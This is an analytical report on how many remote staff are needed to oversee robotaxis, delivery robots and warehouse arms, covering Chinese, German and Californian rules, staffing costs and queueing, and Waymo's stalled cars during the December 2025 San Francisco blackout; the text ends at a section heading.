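China's draft guidelines of August 2022 required every fully automated car to have a safety driver on board or a remote driver, according to TechNode's *China drafts national guidelines for commercial driverless robotaxis* (2022). The Chinese Ministry of Transport's later *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allows fully autonomous taxis to carry passengers in designated areas with no staff on board, if the city government approves and there is at least one "remote safety officer" for every three vehicles. Driverless buses still need a person on board, and in principle trucks do too.

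A remote safety officer does more than Waymo's remote assistants do. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences, a research institute under the transport ministry, described the work in its drafting notes for an industry standard, 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (2025). Before the shift, the officer takes an alcohol test and checks the console, network and cars. The officer then monitors the cars and their surroundings while they drive normally. If something goes wrong, the officer reports it and, depending on how serious it is, takes over the driving, pulls the car over or works with staff on the street. The academy based this on practice at Baidu, Didi, Pony.ai and WeRide, and a center of Wuhan's transport bureau helped with the drafting.

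Three cars per person is a sensible limit for this work. Coventry University's experiments suggested that one person could monitor about five cars, but those participants passed problems to someone else. Even at this strict ratio, a Chinese officer who takes over one car has to stop watching the other two.

### How one operator reached forty

In March 2026, Tony Han, chief executive of the robotaxi company WeRide, told investors that its ratio of remote assistants to vehicles had gone from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40, "making labor cost marginal" (call transcript, WeRide 2026). Both ratios give each assistant far more vehicles than the ministry's 1:3, which the academy was still citing in January 2025.

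The wording of the guidelines may explain part of the gap. They are a trial version, and Georgetown University's CSET, which translated them, had found no final version by October 2025. They cover only vehicles within the industry ministry's product-approval system, which may exclude cars running on test permits. Read literally, the 1:3 ratio also applies only to "fully autonomous" vehicles, the top level of the Chinese standard, which can drive in any conditions a human could manage. No company yet runs taxis at that level. Han describes robotaxis as level 4, one level lower, and the guidelines require a safety officer on board every level 4 taxi.

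The guidelines mention only local requirements stricter than their own, so they don't provide for cities relaxing the ratio. But a city that issues permits under separate testing rules may not consider itself bound by the guidelines. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) described Chinese regulation as still fragmented in April.

The change in the remote worker's job probably matters more than the legal wording. One person can answer requests from 40 cars if the cars seldom send any, but nobody can usefully watch that many. WeRide's figure is for "remote assistance", whereas the ministry's is for officers who monitor the cars and can drive them. Going from three cars to 40 therefore means giving up continuous monitoring, and a regulator who allows it is relying on each car to detect when it needs help.

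Han did not specify which vehicles the 40 includes. If it covers the whole fleet, WeRide had about 28 assistants on duty for its 1,125 robotaxis. If it covers only cars in service, and half were parked, WeRide had about 14 assistants on duty. Waymo's figure of 43 cars per assistant covers its whole fleet, so one company could have twice as many assistants per working car as the other even though their reported ratios are almost the same. WeRide's fleet also includes more than 250 robotaxis outside China, where Chinese rules don't apply.

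If the ratio counts cars in service, it limits how much help they can need. At 1:40, each car can occupy an assistant for at most 2.5 percent of the time on average, or 1.75 percent if assistants are to stay below the 70 percent workload at which performance dropped in earlier studies. At 1:10, the limit would have been 10 percent before allowing for workload. The change could reflect better software, shorter sessions or a smaller reserve of staff, but only a smaller reserve makes the fleet more vulnerable when unusually many cars need help at once.

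In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, Peng uses a broader ratio that counts ground support and logistics staff as well as remote safety operators. He expects that the number of staff per vehicle will not rise significantly as the fleet expands, but a constant ratio would still mean twice as many staff for twice as many cars. Pooling should allow the number of remote operators to grow more slowly than the fleet, while the number of people who clean and retrieve cars probably has to grow in proportion to it.

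China has since drawn up national safety rules that cover robotaxis and take effect on July 1, 2027. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to ensure their systems are as safe as human drivers and include an override that deactivates the system. The safety standard concerns results, so a company could in principle meet it with many or few remote staff.

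### What a person costs per vehicle-hour

Operators want to move away from 1:3 because of the cost of remote staff. The table assumes an illustrative wage of 20 dollars an hour. The last column divides the cost of 24 hours of cover by 15 trips a day, the recent average that Han gave for WeRide's cars in China.

| Vehicles per person | Cost per vehicle-hour | Saving over the row above | Cost per trip |
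|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | — | $32.00 |
| 3 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $10.67 |
| 20 | $1.00 | $5.67 | $1.60 |
| 40 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| 80 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.40 |

At a lower Chinese wage, every figure would shrink in proportion. The table leaves out breaks, training and managers, which would raise them all.

At 1:3, supervision alone could cost most of a taxi fare. Sidley cites an estimate that China will have 500,000 robotaxis by 2030. If all of them were on the road, the ministry's 1:3 ratio would require about 167,000 people on duty at once, while 1:40 would require 12,500. A robotaxi business probably cannot grow to that size if one person must supervise every three cars.

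Beyond 20 cars per person, however, raising the ratio saves little more. Going from three cars per person to 20 cuts the cost by 85 percent, while going from 40 to 80 saves six dollars per car per day, which a single lost fare could cancel. For a company with 20,000 cars, that comes to about 44 million dollars a year. The total may still tempt a company of that size, but its revenue is also far larger, and the saving is only 40 cents a trip.

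Other workers cost much more. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle in 2023. If each worked 40 hours a week for 20 dollars an hour, they would cost about seven dollars per vehicle-hour. That is 28 times what a company saves by going from one remote assistant per 40 vehicles to one per 80. A company that wants to cut costs would do better to start with cleaning, charging and towing.

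Extra remote staff are therefore an inexpensive way to prepare for disruptions. An operator that keeps one remote worker for every 20 vehicles, instead of one for every 40, pays 50 cents more per vehicle-hour and has twice as many people available when a street closes or a network fails.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany regulates the duties of remote staff but doesn't set how many are needed. Since July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required "technical supervision" for every vehicle with an autonomous driving function. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers it proposes. The Act doesn't require continuous monitoring, so one supervisor can cover several vehicles.

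When a vehicle cannot continue on its own, it proposes an alternative maneuver. The supervisor must assess the proposal and may approve it only if the vehicle's data are good enough to judge the situation and the maneuver would not endanger traffic. Under such a rule, a supervisor who cannot tell whether a school bus's lights are flashing should not approve the maneuver. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle enters its minimal risk condition. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must reach that condition by itself.

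The Act sets no deadline in seconds. Its word for "immediately", *unverzüglich*, is a legal term meaning without culpable delay. A supervisor busy with another car may have a good excuse, but the company may not if it planned for too few supervisors. A court would probably settle this only after an accident, so the duty gives an operator a reason to hire enough people but does not specify how many.

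### California's thirty seconds

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized its new rules on April 28, 2026. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the requirements for remote staff are the same for test vehicles and commercial ones.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the state's requirements for remote staff and mentions no staffing ratio. Companies must identify their remote assistants to the DMV, and train and certify them for their tasks. An assistant must be able to immobilize a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. Assistants need a valid driver's license, but the DMV told the committee that a foreign license counts, so Waymo's centers in the Philippines can continue. Remote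 drivers need three years with a license and a clean record. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit.

The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Whenever a company's cars are on public roads, the company must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that lets nearby officials reach remote staff within 30 seconds. The people who answer must have "situational awareness" of the car.

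This rule sets a 30-second limit for answering police officers and firefighters, but no limit for answering a robotaxi that requests help from a traffic lane. The person who answers the telephone may also be unable to get the car moving. A January draft of the rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), included customer support and dispatching in the definition of remote operations support, the group that must take these calls. A company could meet the time limit on every call while a fire engine still waits for an assistant certified to help.

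California also gives officials ways to reduce the number of requests. Emergency officials can send a geofencing message that obliges a company to direct its whole fleet out of an area. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, hours, speed and weather conditions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the company's fleet.

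California's new reporting rules don't cover the time cars spend waiting for remote assistants. The DMV no longer requires the disengagement reports that misled early staffing studies, because it believes they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report collisions, mileage, certain system failures, hard braking during testing, and vehicle immobilizations. If a car blocks a lane for 20 minutes while waiting for an assistant, then receives advice and drives on by itself, the stop doesn't count as an immobilization because nobody had to retrieve the car or drive it away. The state's utilities regulator defines stoppages more broadly for robotaxis, and Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules leave that regulator's separate requirements in place.

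### A ratio or a response time?

A fixed ratio measures how many people a company provides, but the time a car waits for help can change greatly as a fleet grows, even if the ratio stays the same. The table uses the Erlang C formula and the earlier estimates for Cruise, in which each car needs help 3 percent of the time and sessions last 35 seconds. The last column shows how many people would be needed to answer 95 percent of requests within 30 seconds.

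| Cars on the road | People at 1:3 | People at 1:20 | People for 95% within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 | 134 | 20 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 667 | 100 | 63 |

A 1:20 rule would be too weak for the smallest fleet, where 43 percent of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds. For a fleet of 2,000 cars, it would require 37 more people than the response standard does, and a large operator could reasonably complain that it doesn't need them on an ordinary day.

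They become useful during a surge. With 63 people and an offered load of 60, a rise of just over 5 percent in demand would make the queue grow without limit, while 100 people could absorb a rise of two-thirds. If demand tripled, the load would be 180, and only the 1:3 rule would provide enough people. Staffing at that ratio would cost $6.67 per vehicle-hour all year, though it would be needed on only a few days.

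A company can appear to meet a ratio by counting trainees, managers or people on a break, or by leaving parked cars out of the fleet. An inspector can catch most of this with a headcount and a list of cars in service. Checking whether the people at the desks can help is harder, since a remote assistant certified only to inspect cabins would count as much as one who can guide a car around a fire.

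The main weakness of a response-time rule is averaging. Suppose a network failure triples requests for eight hours and all of them are answered late. Those requests make up about 3 percent of the month's total, so the company could still report answering more than 95 percent on time. A regulator would detect the failure by measuring the worst hour instead of the whole month. It would also have to count requests that cars withdraw while waiting, and check a sample of answers, because a deadline encourages assistants to reply before looking properly.

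Incidents in Wuhan show how many vehicles can fail at once. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months after the incidents, which involved about a hundred vehicles, and had restored them by July. Suppose a hundred cars stop at once, each needs five minutes of a person's time, and no other staff can be spared. The last car would be moving again after about 15 minutes with one person for every three cars, but after more than three hours with one for every 40.

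Neither ratio helps if the failure also cuts the connection to remote staff, because then only the car's own fallback protects anyone. A fallback requirement governs what a car does when nobody answers, so it works however many cars are waiting. It can also be easy to meet, since even a car stopped in a traffic lane can satisfy California's definition of a minimal risk condition. The German Act sets a higher goal, which is the greatest possible safety for other road users in the traffic situation. A hundred cars that stop without crashing may still block a dozen streets, so a fallback rule protects a city only if it also covers where the cars stop.

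Mandatory reporting can show a regulator which companies fail when many cars need help at once, though it doesn't help a car that is stuck now. California's immobilization reports must state how long each car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency vehicles, and whether other cars from the same manufacturer were immobilized at the same time, which lets the regulator identify a surge directly. A stop doesn't count if the car eventually moves off under its own control, so a company can keep its numbers low by getting cars to do this, even after a long wait.

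For a large fleet, a response-time limit that applies even in the worst hour would protect the public at a lower cost than a 1:3 staffing ratio. Because companies cannot hire more staff during a blackout, missing the limit would need to have an automatic consequence. A regulator could require the operator to stop accepting new trips and withdraw cars until waits are short again, as Zoox told Markey it is prepared to do. China's trial guidelines already require operators to suspend service when they cannot guarantee safety, and the 2022 draft would have taken all automated cars off the road in bad weather. These measures work best with some warning. In a sudden failure, cars already in traffic still depend on how well they can stop and how many remote staff are on duty.

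## Delivery robots and warehouse arms

When Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, launched its sidewalk robots in February 2025, each remote assistant continuously watched two or three of them. That ratio is similar to China's limit of three taxis per person for staff who watch every car. By December 2026, each assistant was responsible for more than 20 robots, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*.

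Baemin's delivery robots carry groceries from one store in Seoul's Gangnam district to customers up to 2.5 kilometers away. The fleet has grown from four robots to just over 20 and runs 14 hours a day. Lee (2026) reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the robots drive more than 7,000 kilometers a month on their own, or 99.2 percent of their total distance.

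These figures come from a company announcement, with no published study behind them. They don't include how often people intervened, why, or for how long. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes staff helping at crossings, in crowds and when a wheel is stuck, but these are general remarks about sidewalk robots, not data from Woowa.

### Autonomy by distance, time and trip

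The headline of Lee's article gives the 99.2 percent figure as a share of journeys, but the company measured distance. A robot can drive almost the whole distance alone and still need help on most trips.

If an average trip is three kilometers there and back, which is plausible for Woowa's delivery area, the 0.8 percent that people help with is 24 meters. That is slightly more than the width of one six-lane street, so contrary to the headline of Rojas's article, assistants probably don't steer the robots through every crossing. They could still approve every crossing if Woowa counts an approved crossing as autonomous.

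The 24 meters could come from one intervention or several. The table assumes an assistant takes 30 seconds to understand the scene and then moves the robot at one meter per second. It also assumes a 45-minute round trip, since 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*, put the average delivery at about 25 minutes and the robot has to return. If interventions occur at random and average *k* per trip, the share of trips without any is e⁻ᵏ.

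| Distance per intervention | Interventions per trip | Trips without help | Autonomy by time | Staff time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 meters | 4 | 2% | 95% | 2.4 minutes |
| 24 meters | 1 | 37% | 98% | 0.9 minutes |
| 96 meters | 0.25 | 78% | 99% | 0.5 minutes |

In every row, 99.2 percent of the distance is covered autonomously, but the first row requires more than four times as much staff time per trip as the last. Waiting for an assistant would further lower autonomy by time but not autonomy by distance, because a robot covers no distance while standing still.

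*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) counts the times a person took control of a research robot because it left a 400-meter route or hit something. The paper's method needed four interventions, while two versions of an earlier method needed 19 and 11. If each of the four interventions covered only 80 centimeters, 99.2 percent of the distance would still be autonomous.

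Distance will become a poorer measure of autonomy once the robots enter buildings. Woowa plans to deliver to apartment doors in 2027, according to *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026). A robot stuck outside an elevator for ten minutes may need a lot of help, but the share of distance it travels autonomously would hardly change.

### From staff minutes to a staffing ratio

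At three kilometers per trip, Woowa's fleet makes about 2,350 trips a month, or 5.6 per hour of operation. Multiplying this hourly rate by the staff time in the table gives an offered load between 0.05 and 0.22, so a single assistant would be busy 5 to 22 percent of the time.

The load is this low partly because each robot, making 45-minute trips, is out for only about a fifth of its 14-hour day. If all 20 were out at once, as they might be at dinnertime, they would make about 27 trips an hour and the load would be nearly five times as high.

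| Interventions per trip | Load with 20 robots out | Robots per assistant at 70% busy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.07 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 60 |

Woowa's ratio of 20 robots per assistant is therefore plausible unless its robots need many short interventions. But Woowa has only about 20 robots in total, so the ratio doesn't show how many one person could handle. An assistant might be able to manage 35, or might already struggle with 20 on a busy evening.

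Some robots also have to wait when one person works alone. At a load of 0.40, the queueing formula used for Cruise gives an average wait of about 36 seconds. If ten such fleets shared six assistants instead of having one each, the average wait would fall to about eight seconds.

### More interventions with fewer people watching

Lee reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. Total interventions have still risen, because the fleet now makes far more deliveries. Monthly distance has grown 125-fold, from 56 to 7,000 kilometers, while the average distance per order has grown 17 percent. Deliveries have therefore increased roughly 107-fold, and total interventions about 13-fold. These are rough estimates, because the company may have measured the changes from different starting dates.

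The fleet has five times as many robots as at launch, and each robot needs more than twice as many interventions a month. The higher ratio of robots to assistants therefore can't be due to robots needing less help. The first assistants must have spent nearly all their time watching robots that didn't need help. Woowa attributes the higher ratio to a new monitoring system that gives assistants a task only when a robot needs help. WeRide's move to 40 taxis per assistant probably depended on the same change.

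As with taxis, this relies on the robot to detect its own problems. Rojas describes a robot from the US company Serve Robotics that repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that a safety system meant to make it yield had put it in the man's way. An assistant who sees robots only when they request help could miss an incident like this.

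### Robots per person at Serve, Starship and Coco

Serve has more than 2,000 robots, and Rojas reports that its new driving software cut supervisors' interventions by a third. The same software made the robots more than 50 percent faster in difficult, crowded places. It is unclear from Serve's claim whether interventions fell per kilometer or per hour. If they fell by a third per kilometer and the robots drove 50 percent farther each hour, the number per hour would not change, and Serve would need as many supervisors as before.

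Starship Technologies has more than 3,000 robots and has made over ten million deliveries, according to *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026). These figures show that sidewalk delivery can work as a regular service, but they are little help in estimating staffing, because neither depends on how many people answer requests.

The number of robots per remote operator is an incomplete measure of cost, although Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability*, an investor-research summary of an interview with two executives of the delivery company Coco Robotics, treats it as the key measure. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, one assistant for Woowa's 20 robots costs about $3.60 per trip when the robots make 5.6 trips an hour. If the robots were always out, making 27 trips an hour, the same staffing ratio would cost 75 cents per trip.

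Woowa may therefore gain more from extra orders than from a higher ratio. Kim Byung-oh, the head of its robotics lab, said in the same interview with 전 that demand had grown more slowly than the company wanted, even with free delivery. Kim attributed this partly to customers having to come down to the ground floor, and expects the service to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide.

### Help that someone has to give on the street

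A remote assistant can't lift a robot that has tipped over or free a wheel from a gap in the pavement. South Korea required staff to accompany outdoor delivery robots during trials. In July 2022 the government moved to drop that requirement, as Lee Junhyung reported in *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations...Removal of On-site Personnel Accompaniment Requirement*.

Some staff still worked on the street. Cheon's fieldwork in two Seoul districts for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found field operators quietly following supposedly autonomous robots along their routes, while shop staff took on extra work. At one of the two Seoul sites in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), an employee of the robot company moved the food to the outdoor robot by hand. Like Motional's field staff, these people don't count toward a staffing ratio based on remote assistants.

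Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a robot that was stuck. Help from pedestrians keeps the operator's costs down, but it is unreliable late at night or in heavy rain.

*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots by their economic cost, counts physical assistance separately, which is sensible because on-site help takes longer and is harder to share. If one in 100 of Woowa's trips required somebody to retrieve the robot, and each retrieval took half an hour, the work would total only about 12 hours a month, a third of the time that remote sessions would take at one intervention per trip. But somebody would have to be within reach for all 14 hours of every day.

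A company can share remote assistants among cities worldwide, but it needs workers in each city to pick up robots. Starship operates in about 300 areas across eight countries, with an average of around ten robots per area. If every area needed one field worker on duty, Starship would need about one for every ten robots, no matter how many robots each remote assistant could support. Each field worker could cover more robots if Starship added them to existing areas instead of opening new areas with small fleets.

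### Picking arms in warehouses

A warehouse picking arm lifts items out of a bin and puts them in a box or on a conveyor. Some suppliers, including Plus One Robotics, let the arm's software send a picture to a remote worker when it can't find a way to grip an item. The worker can respond by marking a spot on the picture. These requests are short and similar, and the worker doesn't have to predict what traffic or pedestrians will do.

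*Reverse to Advance*, the paper on teaching robots manual tasks, gives a rough idea of how much help such work needs. Its estimates imply that one person could support between 23 and 82 robots, depending on the task, if each assistant is busy at most 70 percent of the time. A commercial arm may need less help than a robot still being taught, but it must handle a much wider range of items.

On-site work can again limit the number of arms per person more than remote help does. Suppose an arm makes 600 picks an hour and needs remote help with one in 100, for five seconds each time. The arm would need 30 seconds of an assistant's time per hour, so one person could support 84 arms at the 70 percent limit. If each arm also drops or jams something every four hours, and clearing it takes five minutes, each arm needs 75 seconds of on-site work per hour. At the same 70 percent limit, one floor worker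 could cover only about 33 arms. However, warehouse floor workers are already nearby and can do other jobs between jams.

Several arms can also need help at the same time. If a supplier changes the packaging of a popular product, every arm that handles it may start sending requests. Waiting for help usually does little harm, because an arm can often set the item aside and pick another. It causes more trouble if most of the bin holds the same product, or if trucks are waiting for the boxes.

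### The cost of waiting on a sidewalk

A delay usually matters less for a sidewalk robot than for a taxi, because the robot has no passenger and its food or groceries can arrive a little late. Kim said that nearly 60 percent of customers collect their order within a minute, so the rest keep the robot waiting longer than the 36 seconds it might wait for an assistant.

Low speed and weight also make mistakes less dangerous. Ko (2026) reported in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* that the newest model weighs less than 100 kilograms and can travel at 15 kilometers an hour. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometers an hour has more than 200 times as much kinetic energy. Remote driving is also easier because the robot moves only about 1.25 meters during a signal delay of 300 milliseconds. But this advantage is shrinking. The previous model was limited to 10 kilometers an hour because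 it weighed more than 100 kilograms. The new one is 8 percent lighter but has about twice as much kinetic energy at top speed.

These differences affect how often a robot should send a request. If a robot's mistakes do a hundredth as much harm as a taxi's and a session costs the same, the earlier formula gives the robot a request threshold a hundred times as high. Sidewalk robots may therefore send fewer requests than taxis even if their software is worse. For the same reason, a high ratio of robots to operators isn't evidence that a robotaxi company can safely use that ratio.

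The robots' advantage also depends on where they stop. A robot stuck on a narrow sidewalk or a curb ramp can force a wheelchair user into the road. One that stops in the middle of a crossing blocks a traffic lane, like a stalled taxi. At five kilometers an hour, a robot needs about 14 seconds to cross a 20-meter street, so one that waits 36 seconds for an assistant partway across could easily still be there when the light changes. An operator with one assistant for 20 robots can avoid most of this danger by having each robot request help from the curb and start crossing only after it gets an answer.

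## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

By the evening of Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E had cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals had gone dark. Waymo's cars requested confirmation that they could cross intersections, and the remote assistants fell behind. A delivery robot can usually wait for an answer at the curb, but these cars waited at intersections across the city, some in the middle of them, and added to the gridlock.

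### From the fire to the pause in service

On January 9, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, asked Waymo how many cars had stalled and when. Waymo's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline and several totals. In February, the city replied with police, fire and emergency records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). This report's timeline combines both filings with the mayor's text messages to Waymo, which the San Francisco Chronicle quoted in a story that Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

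| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them as four-way stops. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters to reach the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it so that other units can get in. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down. |
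| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire in Chinatown. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car keeping a fire truck from the same fire. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and begins parking or recalling its cars. |
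| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the locations are clear. |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals during the first hours. The firefighters' record from 2:20 p.m. does not fit this account well, and neither does a complaint to the city's 311 line at about 2:30. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that the complaint was about a car standing at a dark signal on Geary Boulevard. The two stalled cars were a warning to Waymo two and a half hours before the backlog, though they did not amount to a fleet failure.

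The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transit, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes these figures are far too low because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. Emergency dispatchers received about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more calls for service.

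### 1,593 stoppages, but not 1,593 cars

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of a March 2 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which cannot be right because that is nearly twice the number of cars in the area. The filing's figures average about two stoppages per car, though some cars may have had none and others several.

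The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a stoppage event as one in which a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for a specified time. Waiting at a red light or picking up a passenger does not count. Companies report each event of two minutes or more individually and include those of 30 seconds or more in fleet totals.

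Waymo warned that its total might include cars that were only stuck in traffic, because nobody had reviewed each stop to check whether the car needed help. The total may therefore overstate how often cars waited for an answer. But it omits every stop shorter than two minutes, and a 90-second stop at a busy intersection can hold up many people.

More than 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on autonomously. That figure includes any car that drove away autonomously, even if it first waited 20 minutes for a remote assistant's answer. The SFCTA reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, which matches the remaining 4 percent. Some of those cars were already parked out of traffic.

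Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the stoppages lasted. If all 1,593 had lasted exactly two minutes, cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. If they had averaged ten minutes, the total would have been about 265 hours.

### How a precaution became a backlog

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops but to request confirmation in some cases. It had added this check as a precaution during early deployment and was only then adapting it to the size of its fleet.

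The check takes almost no staff time on a normal day. If each of 1,000 cars meets a dark signal once a week and requests confirmation half the time, remote assistants receive about three requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these take up a minute and a half of one person's time.

Pooling assistants could not absorb the surge in requests, because the blackout made cars across the whole fleet meet dark signals at once. If each of the 1,000 cars meets a dark signal every three minutes and requests confirmation half the time, assistants receive 10,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these requests would keep 83 people busy, more than the roughly 70 whom Waymo has on duty for all its cities. A fleet of 50 cars would need only four people, so Waymo could use the rule for years without discovering how many assistants it would require in a larger fleet.

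The requests did more harm because the cars waited at intersections. Waymo told the regulator that a car in doubt at a dark signal stays where it is until a remote assistant handles its request. This is an important exception to the company's later assurance to the Senate that its cars keep making their own driving decisions while they wait. Fortune quoted a resident who saw five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded iRobot, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers go around a single stalled car, but that several together look dangerous.

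Stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. If five are waiting in line, answering the fourth car's request doesn't help until the three in front have moved. An assistant who opened the five requests in random order would, on average, reach the front car third. The first two answers would have no immediate effect, and the assistant might have to check those cars again once the lane cleared, so the backlog created extra work as well as delay.

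### Was the pool too small?

The example of 83 people shows how such a precaution can overwhelm a pool, but it probably overstates what happened. It assumes 20,000 encounters with dark signals an hour, whereas Waymo reported about 7,000 successful crossings for the whole day. If half of those crossings had each needed a 30-second session, all within two hours, the sessions would have kept only about 15 people busy.

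Something else must have added to the load or slowed the answers. Sessions may have been much longer than usual, because an assistant looking at a jammed intersection has to judge whether the other drivers are taking turns. If each session had taken three minutes, the same confirmations would have needed 88 people. Cars may also have repeated their requests, or sent new ones when gridlock blocked them. Waymo certifies assistants by type of request, so some of the 70 may have been unable to help.

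Poor connectivity, which more staff would not fix, may also have slowed the answers. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In its January filing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the number of requests and did not mention connectivity.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the industry often has inadequate systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when too many arrive. He only speculated that this applied to Waymo, but a poor system could make delays much longer than a shortage of people alone would. Waymo has not published how many requests it received that evening, how long the sessions lasted or how many assistants were available, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay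 came from a shortage of people and how much from poor use of them.

### Fifty-three minutes on the emergency line

The stalled cars also created work for the people who answer Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. Waymo has not explained exactly how the two jobs shared staff, but its senior Event Response Team deals with police as well as collisions and towing.

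Keeping the hotline open would have taken very few people. Even if the dispatchers had been talking for the whole two hours and 36 minutes, their calls would have occupied about half of one person's time over those five hours. If the calls had arrived at random, three people with no other duties could have answered about 98 percent of them immediately. A company can protect an emergency line from a surge by assigning it a few people who don't also work on the general backlog.

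Clearing Grant Avenue would have taken more than a prompt answer. Firefighters told the city that they first try to direct a stalled robotaxi with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away, but even this can depend on reaching someone at Waymo. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars, while Waymo said it was aware of two.

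Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that its crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city had seen a smaller version of the problem on June 8, 2025. During another emergency that day, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. This earlier failure made the hotline's problems in December harder to excuse as new.

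Waymo accepted this part of the criticism. Sam Cooper, its program manager for incident response, told the hearing that the company had not performed well and had since made sure a line would always be open during large events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Since July 2026, California has required Waymo to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, so a repeat would break the rules.

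### Koopman's and Smith's criticisms

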